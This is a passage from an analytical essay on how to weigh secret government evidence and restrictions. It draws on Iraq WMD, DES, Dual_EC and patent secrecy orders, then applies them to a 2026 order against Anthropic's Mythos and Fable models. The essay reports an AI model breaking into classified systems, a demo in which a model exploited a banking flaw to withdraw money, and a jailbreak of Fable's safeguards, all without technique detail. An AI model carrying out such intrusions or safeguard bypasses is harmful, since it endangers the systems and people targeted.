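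Knowing how often a particular agency has been right would help, but US agencies do not systematically score their own estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, add that the agencies' rules for good analysis are only loosely based on research on judgement. An official's assurance that analysts followed proper procedure is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

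#### Single technical facts

These studies have little bearing on technical facts that only insiders know. Nobody can look up the result of next year's election, even in classified files, and newspapers report much of what helps predict it. But if Mythos got past a login on a classified network, a log probably recorded it. A competent official who has read the log will almost always be right about whether it happened, while good forecasters without it can only estimate, however many of them there are.

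Judging how dangerous the result was is more like answering the questions in the contests. To judge whether attackers will soon have the same ability, an official has to predict what other developers will release and how quickly organisations will patch their systems, and the log can't show either. Someone could therefore reasonably accept the NSA's word on what the model did and still disagree with the agency about what to do next.

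### Iraq's weapons and Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement, stating that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

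The estimate's claim that Iraq had biological weapons factories on trucks rested mostly on an informant codenamed Curveball, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence interviewed him and passed almost 100 reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but would not let American officers question him. Nearly all of the Americans' thick secret file was one man's story, received second hand. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made it up.

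Satellite photographs gave analysts a reason to doubt Curveball, because they showed a wall at one site where he said the trucks drove through. According to the commission, analysts speculated that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. By that reasoning, his story would fit the photographs whether or not they showed a wall. The agencies also treated other informants as confirming his story, including one whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator.

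The public heard even less of the uncertainty than officials did. In the classified estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. The Senate intelligence committee found in 2004 that the public version, released in October 2002, had dropped phrases such as "we judge" and obscured the disagreements between agencies.

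In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council as though their existence were well established. Some CIA officers later said they had passed on German doubts about Curveball before the speech. The agency's leaders denied receiving such a warning, and Powell said nobody had told him about the doubts.

Both competence and candour failed, though perhaps nobody deliberately lied. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. But the people who shortened the estimate for the public removed doubts, and officials who wanted to make the case for war had little reason to put them back. The confident public version made it harder for outsiders to find the weak points in the analysis. If readers had known that the claim about mobile factories depended on one man whom the Americans couldn't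 question, many would have asked about him.

Officials can give the public a badly unbalanced account without saying anything false, because they still have a good deal of freedom to choose which doubts to publish. In *An inquiry into the dynamics of government secrecy*, Aftergood (2013) argues that vague classification rules let bureaucratic self-interest influence what stays secret. In *Secret Reason-Giving*, Deeks observes that the executive branch makes many classified decisions alone, whereas agencies and judges usually have to give public reasons that others can examine.

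The warnings about Ukraine came from many of the same agencies as the claims about Iraq's weapons, but they were easier to test. Commercial satellites had photographed the Russian troops, and officials were predicting an event within weeks. When a search for hidden weapons in Iraq failed, officials could say that Iraq had hidden them well. Officials risk their reputations when they make a claim that others can soon check, which is some reason to believe them.

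### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In late 1968, Henry Kissinger was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser. Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who later leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War known as the Pentagon Papers, recalls in his memoir *Secrets* (2002) advising Kissinger that he would soon receive clearances he hadn't known existed.

Ellsberg said Kissinger would be exhilarated, and then feel foolish for having written about these subjects for years without the secret information. After a couple of weeks he would get used to having it and start to think that everyone without it was a fool. He would need two or three years to learn how limited it was and how often it misled people. By then he would find it very hard to learn from anyone who lacked a clearance, because he would keep wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew.

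Ellsberg was recounting a private conversation more than 30 years later, by which time he had become a famous critic of government secrecy. His account is one insider's experience, so it can't show how often clearances have this effect. It does suggest how access can damage competence, because an official who gains the secret file may lose the benefit of what uncleared experts know. In a law review article, Hathaway (2021) likewise includes bad decisions among the ways secrecy harms national security.

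An official who knew about the NSA's test of Mythos might have dismissed the security experts' letter because its signatories hadn't seen the results, and might even have been right. But the letter was about how Mythos compared with other models, so the official should have been able to say whether the secret evidence included such a comparison. If the NSA had given other models the same test and they had failed, officials could probably have told the public so without describing any flaws. An official who can say which outside objection the secret evidence answers deserves more trust than one who only says that the critics don't know everything.

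### Lawmakers briefed on Mythos

Senator Warner had much better access than the public, and as a member of the opposition he had no obvious reason to help the administration defend its order. But his claim that Mythos broke into almost all classified systems repeated a spoken summary. Even if he was sincere, he had limited access to the underlying evidence and may have misunderstood a technical result. The NSA and Anthropic, which according to the Associated Press had worked together on the tests, both declined to comment.

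Two weeks after Warner spoke, Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, was also alarmed by Mythos. The News International's *It's scary* (2026) reports that he had attended a closed-door demonstration in which Anthropic told the model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts. The model did so, then found and fixed the same flaw. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) describes what appears to be the same event and adds that the lawmaker thought most colleagues did not understand what the technology meant. Both articles relied on Punchbowl News, so they count as one report.

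Garbarino saw the model work, which is better evidence than hearing about it. But Anthropic chose the task, and it had an interest in impressing people who oversee its industry. A lawmaker also can't easily tell from a demonstration whether a feat is exceptional or several other models could repeat it. How impressive this theft was depends on how well defended the banking system was. A successful theft from a bank account is not evidence of what happened on the NSA's networks, so Garbarino's alarm does not corroborate Warner's claim about them.

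The two men at least had different briefers. Agreement between a Democrat and a Republican adds less when both have heard the same briefing. Suppose a briefer calls a model dangerous 90% of the time when it is dangerous and 30% of the time when it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. Each lawmaker who hears that claim repeats it 90% of the time. If the briefer doesn't make the claim, each lawmaker still has a 40% chance of making it, through misunderstanding or for political reasons.

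One lawmaker's statement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and matching statements from two lawmakers have a ratio of about 2.1. Ten matching statements bring the ratio to almost exactly 3, its upper limit. Their agreement makes it nearly certain that the briefer called the model dangerous, but none of the lawmakers knows whether the briefer was right. From a 20% prior, one lawmaker's statement would raise the probability to 28%, and ten would raise it to 43%.

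Bipartisan agreement helps rule out the possibility that one party invented or distorted the claim. It can be stronger evidence if some members question the briefer closely, call other witnesses or send staff to read the underlying records, as a review panel with its own access might. Every senator could read the full classified estimate before the 2002 vote on the Iraq war, but the Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six had read past the summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, did read it. He voted against the war and later complained that the public version had left out important doubts.

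In November, Warner agreed with the administration that there was no sign of a cyberattack behind the outages. As a Democrat, he could have gained from accusing it of a cover-up, so his agreement is stronger evidence than the word of another administration official. But if he was relying on the same investigators as the administration's witnesses, a mistake by those investigators would have misled all of them.

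## What a secret restriction on a technology shows

Officials sometimes act on a danger they won't explain. A restriction is a government order that limits access to, publication of or trade in a technology. It is usually stronger evidence than a statement, because officials risk little by making a statement, while an order can lead to lawsuits, angry companies and the loss of a useful tool. Officials who accept those risks must have believed or wanted something strongly enough to think the order worthwhile.

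### What an order costs and who pays

Suppose officials who are seriously alarmed by a technology would issue a public warning 90% of the time, and officials who aren't would issue one 50% of the time to look vigilant. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favor of alarm. If alarmed officials would impose a costly restriction 40% of the time and the others 4% of the time, the ratio for a restriction is 10. If the prior probability of alarm is 20%, a warning raises it to 31% and a restriction raises it to 71%.

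Those figures describe the officials' beliefs. The probability that the technology is dangerous also depends on how often such officials are right. Suppose half of the technologies that alarm them are dangerous, along with 10% of those that don't. Learning of the restriction then raises the probability of danger from 18% to only 39%.

Motives complicate this further. Roughly, officials will impose a restriction when

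p × H + B > C

where p is the probability they give to the harm, H is its size, B is anything else they gain from the order, such as hurting a company they dislike, and C is the cost they expect to bear. Outsiders learn only that the left side was larger. If H is 100, C is 10 and B is zero, the officials must have thought the harm at least 10% likely. If B is 8, a probability just above 2% would have been enough. If H is 1,000 and B is zero, 1% would do, so people who think a technology is probably harmless may still restrict it if the worst case is catastrophic.

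C includes only the losses that officials expect to bear themselves. An order that ruins an inventor may require only a signature from the official who requests it, in which case it is hardly better evidence than a press statement.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and its computers. The resulting cipher became a US government standard in 1977, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA advised IBM on the design, and neither would explain parts of it. As with a secret restriction, outsiders had to judge the NSA's intervention without knowing the reasons for it, although nobody restricted the cipher itself.

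DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, using a secret 56-bit key, and repeats the same scrambling step 16 times. In each step, eight lookup tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. The government published the tables but not the reasons for choosing them. Many people suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages without the key. At a National Bureau of Standards workshop, participants questioned whether a public standard should rest on classified criteria. Critics also thought the key was too short.

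#### The tables

In 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Each step of DES combines both messages with the same part of the key, using an operation written ⊕ that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. When the attacker compares the two results, the key cancels out:

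(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker can therefore follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key, until that difference reaches an S-box. A badly chosen S-box turns a given input difference into a predictable output difference. With many pairs of messages, the attacker can use these patterns to find the key.

The DES tables resisted this attack much better than random ones would have. Coppersmith, who helped design the cipher at IBM, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The IBM team knew about the attack by 1974 and required that, for any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible input pairs could produce the same output difference. An attacker's prediction of the output difference is therefore right at most a quarter of the time at each S-box the difference passes through. If it passes through 20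 S-boxes that behave independently, the chance that every prediction is right is at most (1/4)^20, or about one in a trillion. Biham and Shamir's best attack needed the target to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages.

IBM had kept the criteria secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. The secret criteria made the standard stronger, but outsiders did not get the explanation until 17 years after its adoption.

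It is still not entirely clear who was responsible for which parts of the S-box design. Richard "Dickie" George, a senior NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, said in 2011 that the agency "had to change the S-boxes" to make them strong enough, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). But the 1978 Senate inquiry had reported that the NSA did not tamper with the design, and Coppersmith describes the design criteria as his team's work. George also said that notes from the NSA's evaluation teams did not always agree. These disagreements don't affect the finding that the S-boxes were strong, because Biham and Shamir could test them without trusting anyone's account.

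#### The key

Suspicion of the key was justified. The NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56, according to a declassified NSA history quoted in an encyclopedia article in SolarSPELL, a digital library. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys. Cutting the key to 56 bits made trying every possible key 256 times easier, and cutting it to 48 would have made this 65,536 times easier.

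In the 1970s, searching through every possible DES encryption key seemed far too expensive for almost anyone except a government. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener proposed a practical machine for doing it, according to O'Reilly's *The EFS DES-Cracker*. Five years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a DES key in under three days.

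So the NSA had supported strong tables and a weak key in the same standard. This makes sense if it wanted a cipher that nobody could break by clever mathematics but that an agency with very powerful computers might break by brute force. Neither assuming that the NSA sabotaged everything it touched nor trusting it completely would have led to the right conclusion about both the tables and the key.

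### Dual_EC

About 30 years after DES, the NSA supplied another component for a public standard and again declined to explain part of it. The component, Dual_EC, generates random numbers, which computers use to make secret keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, included Dual_EC in a standard in June 2006.

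Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, trace its history and explain how the back door works. The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but very hard to work backwards to find the number. The generator holds a secret number s. It produces its output from the point sQ and its next secret number from the point sP. Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can recover the point sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

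d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

This gives them the generator's next secret number, from which they can compute all later output. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Whoever chose P and Q could have kept d. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q had come from. Johnson replied that there was another way to generate Q, which would have made d much harder to know, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The email did not become public until 2014.

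Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, found the possible back door in the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG without classified evidence and announced it in August 2007. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, added that the generator was too slow for anyone to use willingly, and advised people to avoid it. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number needed to use the back door, and kept Dual_EC in the standard. The NSA explained that it had generated the standard's elliptic-curve points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification.

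In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default in one of RSA's products.

The number d has never become public. To test whether the back door worked in practice, Bernstein and colleagues joined other researchers in replacing P and Q in four widely used software libraries with points whose d they knew. They could then recover the generator's secret number within seconds in one library and in about three hours in another. One of the four needed a bug fixed before Dual_EC would run. George, by then retired, said in 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and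 slow, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA.

In both cases, an outsider who looked only at the NSA's conduct would have seen the agency help with a standard and keep some of its reasons secret. That conduct is about as likely under protection as under sabotage, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. The published designs were far more useful, because outsiders could test the DES tables and prove that Dual_EC had room for a secret key. They could also see that NIST refused to certify products whose makers chose their own points, even though allowing this would have easily closed off the NSA's possible access.

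### Secrecy orders on cryptography

The NSA also tried to slow the spread of cryptography outside government. According to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980), the agency's stated concerns were that open research might lead foreign governments to adopt codes it couldn't break, or might reveal principles that protected American messages. Researchers suspected that the agency simply wanted to control their field.

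In April 1977, two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's staff had already checked and found no directive that covered research. The Senate committee later found no law, policy or regulation to support the claim either. That July, an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a publisher of engineering journals that discussing cryptography could break the arms export rules. Many researchers took this as a threat from the agency, but the committee concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

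#### George Davida's cipher device

On 21 April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order to keep his invention secret. His university's research foundation had applied for a patent on a cipher device, and the NSA had asked the Patent Office to suppress it. Davida faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he discussed the device with anyone outside the government. The order included no explanation of the danger. It also required him to report the names of people who had seen the work. He couldn't easily do that, because his department might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked.

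The story reached the national press, and the government withdrew the order on 15 June, after eight weeks. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) attributes the withdrawal to the university's contacts, not to a formal appeal. That October, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, called the order a "bureaucratic error". The material was already in the open literature, and a middle manager had been able to request the order without anyone more senior reviewing it.

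#### The voice scrambler

At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order against Carl Nicolai and two other inventors, who had applied to patent a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones. Time reported that NSA officials had been impressed enough to offer the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and that the inventors refused both. Nicolai accused the agency of trying to keep Americans' calls easy to bug. The government lifted the order in October 1978, after about six months.

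This time the director, Inman, made the decision himself. A reader's comment on Bruce Schneier's post *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal NSA article on the dispute. The agency's research and communications security directorates opposed the order. One official noted that the scrambler used well-known techniques in a sophisticated way, and that it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were public. The operations directorate wanted the order, and Inman chose to err on the side of national security. He had mentioned the disagreement in 1978, but the agency did not release the article until 2021.

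An outsider in 1978 might have concluded from the order that "the NSA" considered the scrambler dangerous, though most of the directorates that assessed it did not. According to Inman, the inventors' publicists argued that a device good enough for the NSA to restrict was good enough to buy. The order was some evidence that the scrambler worked well, since eavesdroppers would have little reason to worry about a useless one, but it didn't show that the device was better than other scramblers the agency had not restricted.

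#### How the dispute ended

The pressure continued after the two withdrawals. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist, that it would not fund parts of his research proposal. Inman said the NSA wanted to fund the work instead, but Adleman worried that the agency might later classify it. In 1981 a group of academics and officials settled on a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication.

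Inman later changed his mind about the threat. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (2015), a post on a security company's blog, quotes him saying he would have been more interested in how quickly the new systems could become available. His earlier alarm seems to have been sincere. The two orders drew attention to the inventions he wanted to keep quiet, and he gave the first press interview by an NSA director partly to deal with the consequences.

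### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, wrote an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories. The magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy, and the government sued to stop publication.

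Under the unusually broad Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if they have never seen a government document. The government argued that the article would help other countries build hydrogen bombs sooner, and several cabinet secretaries signed statements supporting this. The magazine's editors suspected that officials were using secrecy to shield the weapons programme from public debate.

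Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He didn't think the article would let a reader build a bomb at home, but he decided that wrongly allowing publication, which could contribute to nuclear war, would be a worse mistake than wrongly silencing a magazine. In terms of the inequality, H was so large that even a small p could justify the order.

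In May a researcher for the defence found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs in a public library at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake and withdrew it. On 16 September a newspaper in Wisconsin published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that included much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

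The suit was strong evidence about what officials believed, because American judges almost never block publication in advance and officials had risked a humiliating defeat in court. By trying to keep Morland's idea secret, officials also signaled to foreign weapons designers that he was probably close to the truth, since they would have had little reason to fight so hard over a design that was completely wrong.

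The evidence that publication was dangerous was much weaker. Besides knowledge of the principle, building a hydrogen bomb requires an atomic bomb to set it off, special materials and a great deal of engineering. No country is publicly known to have built one with the article's help. But the government dropped the case because the information was already out, so this did not show that officials had stopped believing in the danger.

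### The Invention Secrecy Act

The orders against Davida and Nicolai were issued under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. Patent examiners pass sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency head decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An order lasts a year, but agencies can renew it indefinitely (USPTO, 2025). Some orders only restrict exports, while others forbid almost all disclosure (Federation of American Scientists, *Invention Secrecy*).

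At the end of September 2024 there were 6,471 orders in effect. Figures that the Federation of American Scientists has compiled from Patent Office reports show a sharp rise in new ones:

| Fiscal year | In effect at end of year | New | Withdrawn | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
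| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gave more recent but less reliable figures, putting the total at 6,543 and the number of new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025 at 18.

The government probably already owned or had paid for most of the work it restricted, so the rise does not mean that eight times as many people made dangerous inventions in 2024 as in 2020. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders, and 145 were of the type that controls exports. This pattern is old. The House Committee on Government Operations reported that 200 of the 243 new orders in fiscal 1979 covered applications that already carried classification markings when the Patent Office received them.

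Most of the burden of a secrecy order falls on the inventor. Inventors can claim compensation, but the Defense Department received only 29 claims between 1945 and 1980, about one for every thousand orders. The Patent Office could not overrule an agency, and as of 1980 no court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate. An ordinary secrecy order is therefore weak evidence of strong belief, because an official could request one with little burden and little risk of having to defend it.

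Secrecy orders can also outlast the reasons for them. In 1963 the government imposed one on a patent application for tiles that absorb radar waves. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because the technology had advanced, but the order stayed in force until February 1975. For decades, a declared national emergency had let agencies keep such orders without reviewing them. When agencies had to justify each order in 1978 and 1979, they renewed about 3,300. The total had been between 4,100 and 5,100 for the previous 20 years, so agencies were probably unwilling to defend hundreds of them.

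### What base rate the cases support

| Case | Official reason | Outside suspicion | What came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES tables | None in public | A trap door | The tables resisted a secret method of attack | 13 years to the attack's publication, 17 to the designers' account |
| DES key | 56 bits was enough | The NSA wanted to be able to search the keys | The NSA had pushed for 48 bits | About 30 years |
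| Dual_EC | The NSA had chosen the points securely | A back door | Leaked memos appeared to confirm it | 7 years |
| Davida's device | National security | Control of academic research | A middle manager's mistake | 6 months |
| Nicolai's scrambler | National security | The NSA wanted to keep listening to calls | The NSA was divided | 6 months, then 43 years for the details |
| *The Progressive* | Other countries would build bombs sooner | Officials wanted to avoid debate | Similar material was in a public library | 2 months |
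| Invention Secrecy Act | National security | The government took ideas without paying | Few claims for compensation, and some orders outlasted their reasons | 29 years to the House report |

The government tried to suppress the work of Davida, Nicolai and Morland, and in all three cases much of the material was already public. A forecaster who started by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would now estimate that this happens in (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%, of cases. With only three cases, the forecaster should still allow about a 5% chance that the true rate is below 47%.

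A bigger problem is that mistaken restrictions may be more likely than sound ones to become famous. Suppose 10 of every 100 restrictions are mistaken, and 30% of mistaken ones become public scandals, compared with 1% of sound ones. On average, 3 mistaken restrictions and 0.9 sound ones would become scandals, so about 77% of the famous cases would be mistakes even though only 10% of all restrictions are. Davida could fight his order partly because his work was already public. An inventor with a dangerous secret might have kept quiet, and the order might still be in force.

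Successful sabotage can also stay hidden. Without the Snowden documents, Dual_EC might still look like a suspicious mistake. So the cases can't show how often the NSA weakens standards, and they certainly can't give a rate for the Commerce Department, which acts under different laws and for different reasons. They are more useful for identifying explanations worth considering, including some that neither officials nor their critics are likely to suggest, such as a clerk's error.

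### Applying the cases to an AI model

The most useful question from the older cases is whether people could already get the same thing elsewhere, which outsiders can often answer without secret evidence. The NSA staff who opposed the order against Nicolai pointed to similar systems that were already public, and the defence in the hydrogen-bomb case found a report on a library shelf. For an AI model, outsiders can give other models the same tasks. If those models do as well, restricting only one model probably achieves little, even if officials sincerely fear it. This test is less decisive if officials are worried about abilities that outsiders don't know to test for.

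A restriction is stronger evidence of officials' alarm when they expected it to harm the government too. The June 2026 order mostly harmed Anthropic and its customers, so it is weaker evidence of alarm than the size of the disruption might suggest. An unnamed official said the NSA's own testers lost access to Mythos, which would be a real loss to the government. But officials may not have foreseen that loss, and it is evidence of how strongly they felt only if they did.

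An AI company usually runs its model on its own computers, so the government can have it switched off and later switched back on, whereas nobody can take back a published bomb design. Officials who know they can reverse an order in a few weeks may impose it on thin evidence and investigate afterwards. A reversible order is therefore weaker evidence that officials are convinced of a danger than the suit against *The Progressive* was. But such an order is a sensible way to handle a danger they don't yet understand.

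Independent testing is harder with AI. Anyone could study DES and Dual_EC because the designs were public, and people without access to secret files produced the proof that settled each argument. A commercial model's weights are normally secret, so outside researchers lose access when the model is taken offline. If it later returns with different safeguards, they can't easily check what the old version would have done.

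#### What a quick withdrawal implies

Agencies rarely withdraw secrecy orders on patents quickly. In fiscal 2024 they withdrew 40, less than 1% of those in force when the year began. The government lifted the June 2026 AI order after 18 days, faster than it backed down in any of the three famous cases. But an order against a popular product brings complaints every day, while a patent order can stay in force for decades without causing trouble for the agency that requested it. The faster reversal therefore doesn't make the AI order 100 times more likely to have been a mistake.

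The older withdrawals also had different causes. The order against Davida was an error, and publicity helped to expose it. Inman had approved the order against Nicolai despite objections from his own staff, and it ended after the inventors protested. In the hydrogen-bomb case, officials gave up because the secret had become public. Officials might quickly withdraw a restriction on an AI company for another reason, since a developer can change its safeguards or agree to new conditions.

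Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to a serious danger that nobody can fix quickly, 30% to a serious danger that the company can fix quickly, and 50% to a danger that officials overestimated. Suppose also that the chance that officials withdraw the restriction within three weeks is 5% in the first case and 50% in each of the others. If they do withdraw it that quickly, the probabilities become about 2%, 37% and 61%. The forecaster can then nearly rule out a serious danger that nobody could fix quickly, but the chance that the danger was serious has fallen only from 50% to 39%.

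To separate the two remaining explanations, the forecaster would need to know what changed before the order ended. If the company had added a safeguard that blocked the reported jailbreak, a real and fixable danger would become more likely, although a company might add a safeguard it thought unnecessary to get its product back. If the same model returned with the same safeguards, officials had probably either overestimated the danger or settled for something else they wanted.

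## Comparing rival explanations

The quick withdrawal is one of several clues to why the government acted in June 2026. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an intelligence method, an analyst scores each piece of evidence against every rival explanation and favours the one that the evidence contradicts least. The method is designed to prevent the common mistake of picking the explanation that seems most likely and then looking for evidence that fits it. People who do this usually find some, because most evidence fits more than one explanation.

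### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the method for analysts working on especially difficult problems. He described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), a chapter of his book on the psychology of intelligence work. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, ideally with people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each explanation, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
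3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Rank the explanations by trying to disprove them.
6. Ask how the ranking would change if the few most important items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, including the losers.
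8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer thought the third step differed most from ordinary reasoning. The analyst compares each item of evidence with every explanation before moving to the next item. This shows how "diagnostic" the item is, meaning how well it separates the explanations. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill, but it is a poor guide to which illness the patient has. In Bayesian terms, a diagnostic item has a likelihood ratio far from 1.

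In the fifth step, the analyst looks down each column and counts the contradictions. Heuer wanted analysts to pay much less attention to supporting evidence, because anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit a reasonable explanation. One clear contradiction may be enough to reject an explanation. He called the count only a rough ranking, since some contradictions matter more than others, and he insisted that the analyst make the final decision.

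He also warned against dropping an explanation just because no evidence supports it yet. An explanation can be unproven without being disproved, and people who have dropped it will not look for evidence that might support it.

### The June order in a table

There are at least five explanations for the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5:

- Jailbreak alone: officials assessed Amazon's finding carefully and judged it dangerous in itself.
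- Classified test: the NSA's results with Mythos had made officials less willing to tolerate any bypass of the safeguards.
- Foreign access: officials suspected that people linked to China were using the models.
- Conflict: officials wanted to hurt Anthropic for political or commercial reasons.
- Misreading: officials misunderstood a minor finding because they were in a hurry.

The fourth step removes two prominent facts from the comparison. The government published no technical evidence, which could happen under any of the five explanations. Officials also acted within about a day of hearing about the jailbreak, as they would have if they were alarmed or had been waiting for a pretext.

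The table below marks six other items with a plus if they fit an explanation and a minus if they count against it. The marks are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably change several.

| Evidence | Jailbreak alone | Classified test | Foreign access | Conflict | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order restricted only foreign nationals and users abroad | − | − | + | + | − |
| It covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5 | − | + | + | + | + |
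| The NSA reportedly wanted export controls before Fable came out | − | + | + | + | − |
| Officials say they first asked Anthropic for a fix | + | + | + | − | + |
| An outside expert found Amazon's report unalarming | − | + | + | + | + |
| The government lifted the order after 18 days | + | − | − | + | + |
| Contradictions | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second row counts against the jailbreak explanation because Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards, and a flaw in those safeguards was no reason to restrict Mythos 5, which went to selected organisations. The row does not count against the misreading explanation, because officials in a hurry might not have distinguished between the two models.

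The last row is a minus for the classified test because the underlying model could presumably still do at the end of June whatever it had done for the NSA. It is also a minus for foreign access because 18 days is a short time to settle a suspicion about China. Both minuses are weak because Anthropic might have improved its safeguards or its checks on customers in that time.

On this count, foreign access and conflict are the best explanations, with one contradiction each. Much of their lead comes from the first row.

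### Checking the key assumptions

Heuer observed that when an analysis is wrong, the cause is often an assumption that nobody questioned. In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists the beliefs that a conclusion depends on and asks, for each one, why it might be false and how the conclusion would then change.

The first row of the table assumes that the order's wording reveals its purpose. But according to Axios' source at Anthropic, officials had already demanded that the company take both models down altogether. If so, they wanted to cut off Americans too, and may have used export rules only because those rules let them act quickly. The wording would then fit all five explanations. Without the first row, the jailbreak explanation has three contradictions and each of the others has one, so foreign access and conflict are no longer ahead.

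Three more assumptions deserve a check:

| Assumption | Reason to doubt it | Effect if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Katie Moussouris, the outside expert, saw what the officials saw | She read Amazon's report, but officials may have had other technical evidence | The jailbreak explanation loses a contradiction |
| The NSA's concerns influenced the order | The Commerce Department issued it, and the account of the NSA's lobbying comes from unnamed sources | The NSA row no longer helps to separate the explanations |
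| The officials had one shared reason | Several departments were involved, and agencies often disagree internally | The question needs a separate answer for each department |

The third assumption is the most troublesome because the whole table depends on it. The columns treat "officials" as one person, which would have hidden the NSA's internal split over Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler. In June, the treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the NSA could each have supported the order for a different reason.

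### Checking for deception

An analyst should also ask whether someone has arranged the evidence to mislead. Heuer suggests considering a potential deceiver's motive, opportunity and means, and what they could gain or lose by deceiving. He used India's 1998 nuclear tests as an example. US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argued that analysts should have considered whether India was secretly preparing a test and, if so, whether they would expect to see any signs of it. If India was good at hiding its preparations, the lack of signs was only weak evidence that no test was coming.

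In the June case, Semafor claimed that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. Officials defending the order had a motive and an easy opportunity to plant that claim, and little to lose by doing so, but this doesn't show that anyone did.

Anthropic had a motive to make the jailbreak sound trivial and could choose which details to describe. But officials had Amazon's report and could have contradicted a false description, so lying about its contents would have been risky.

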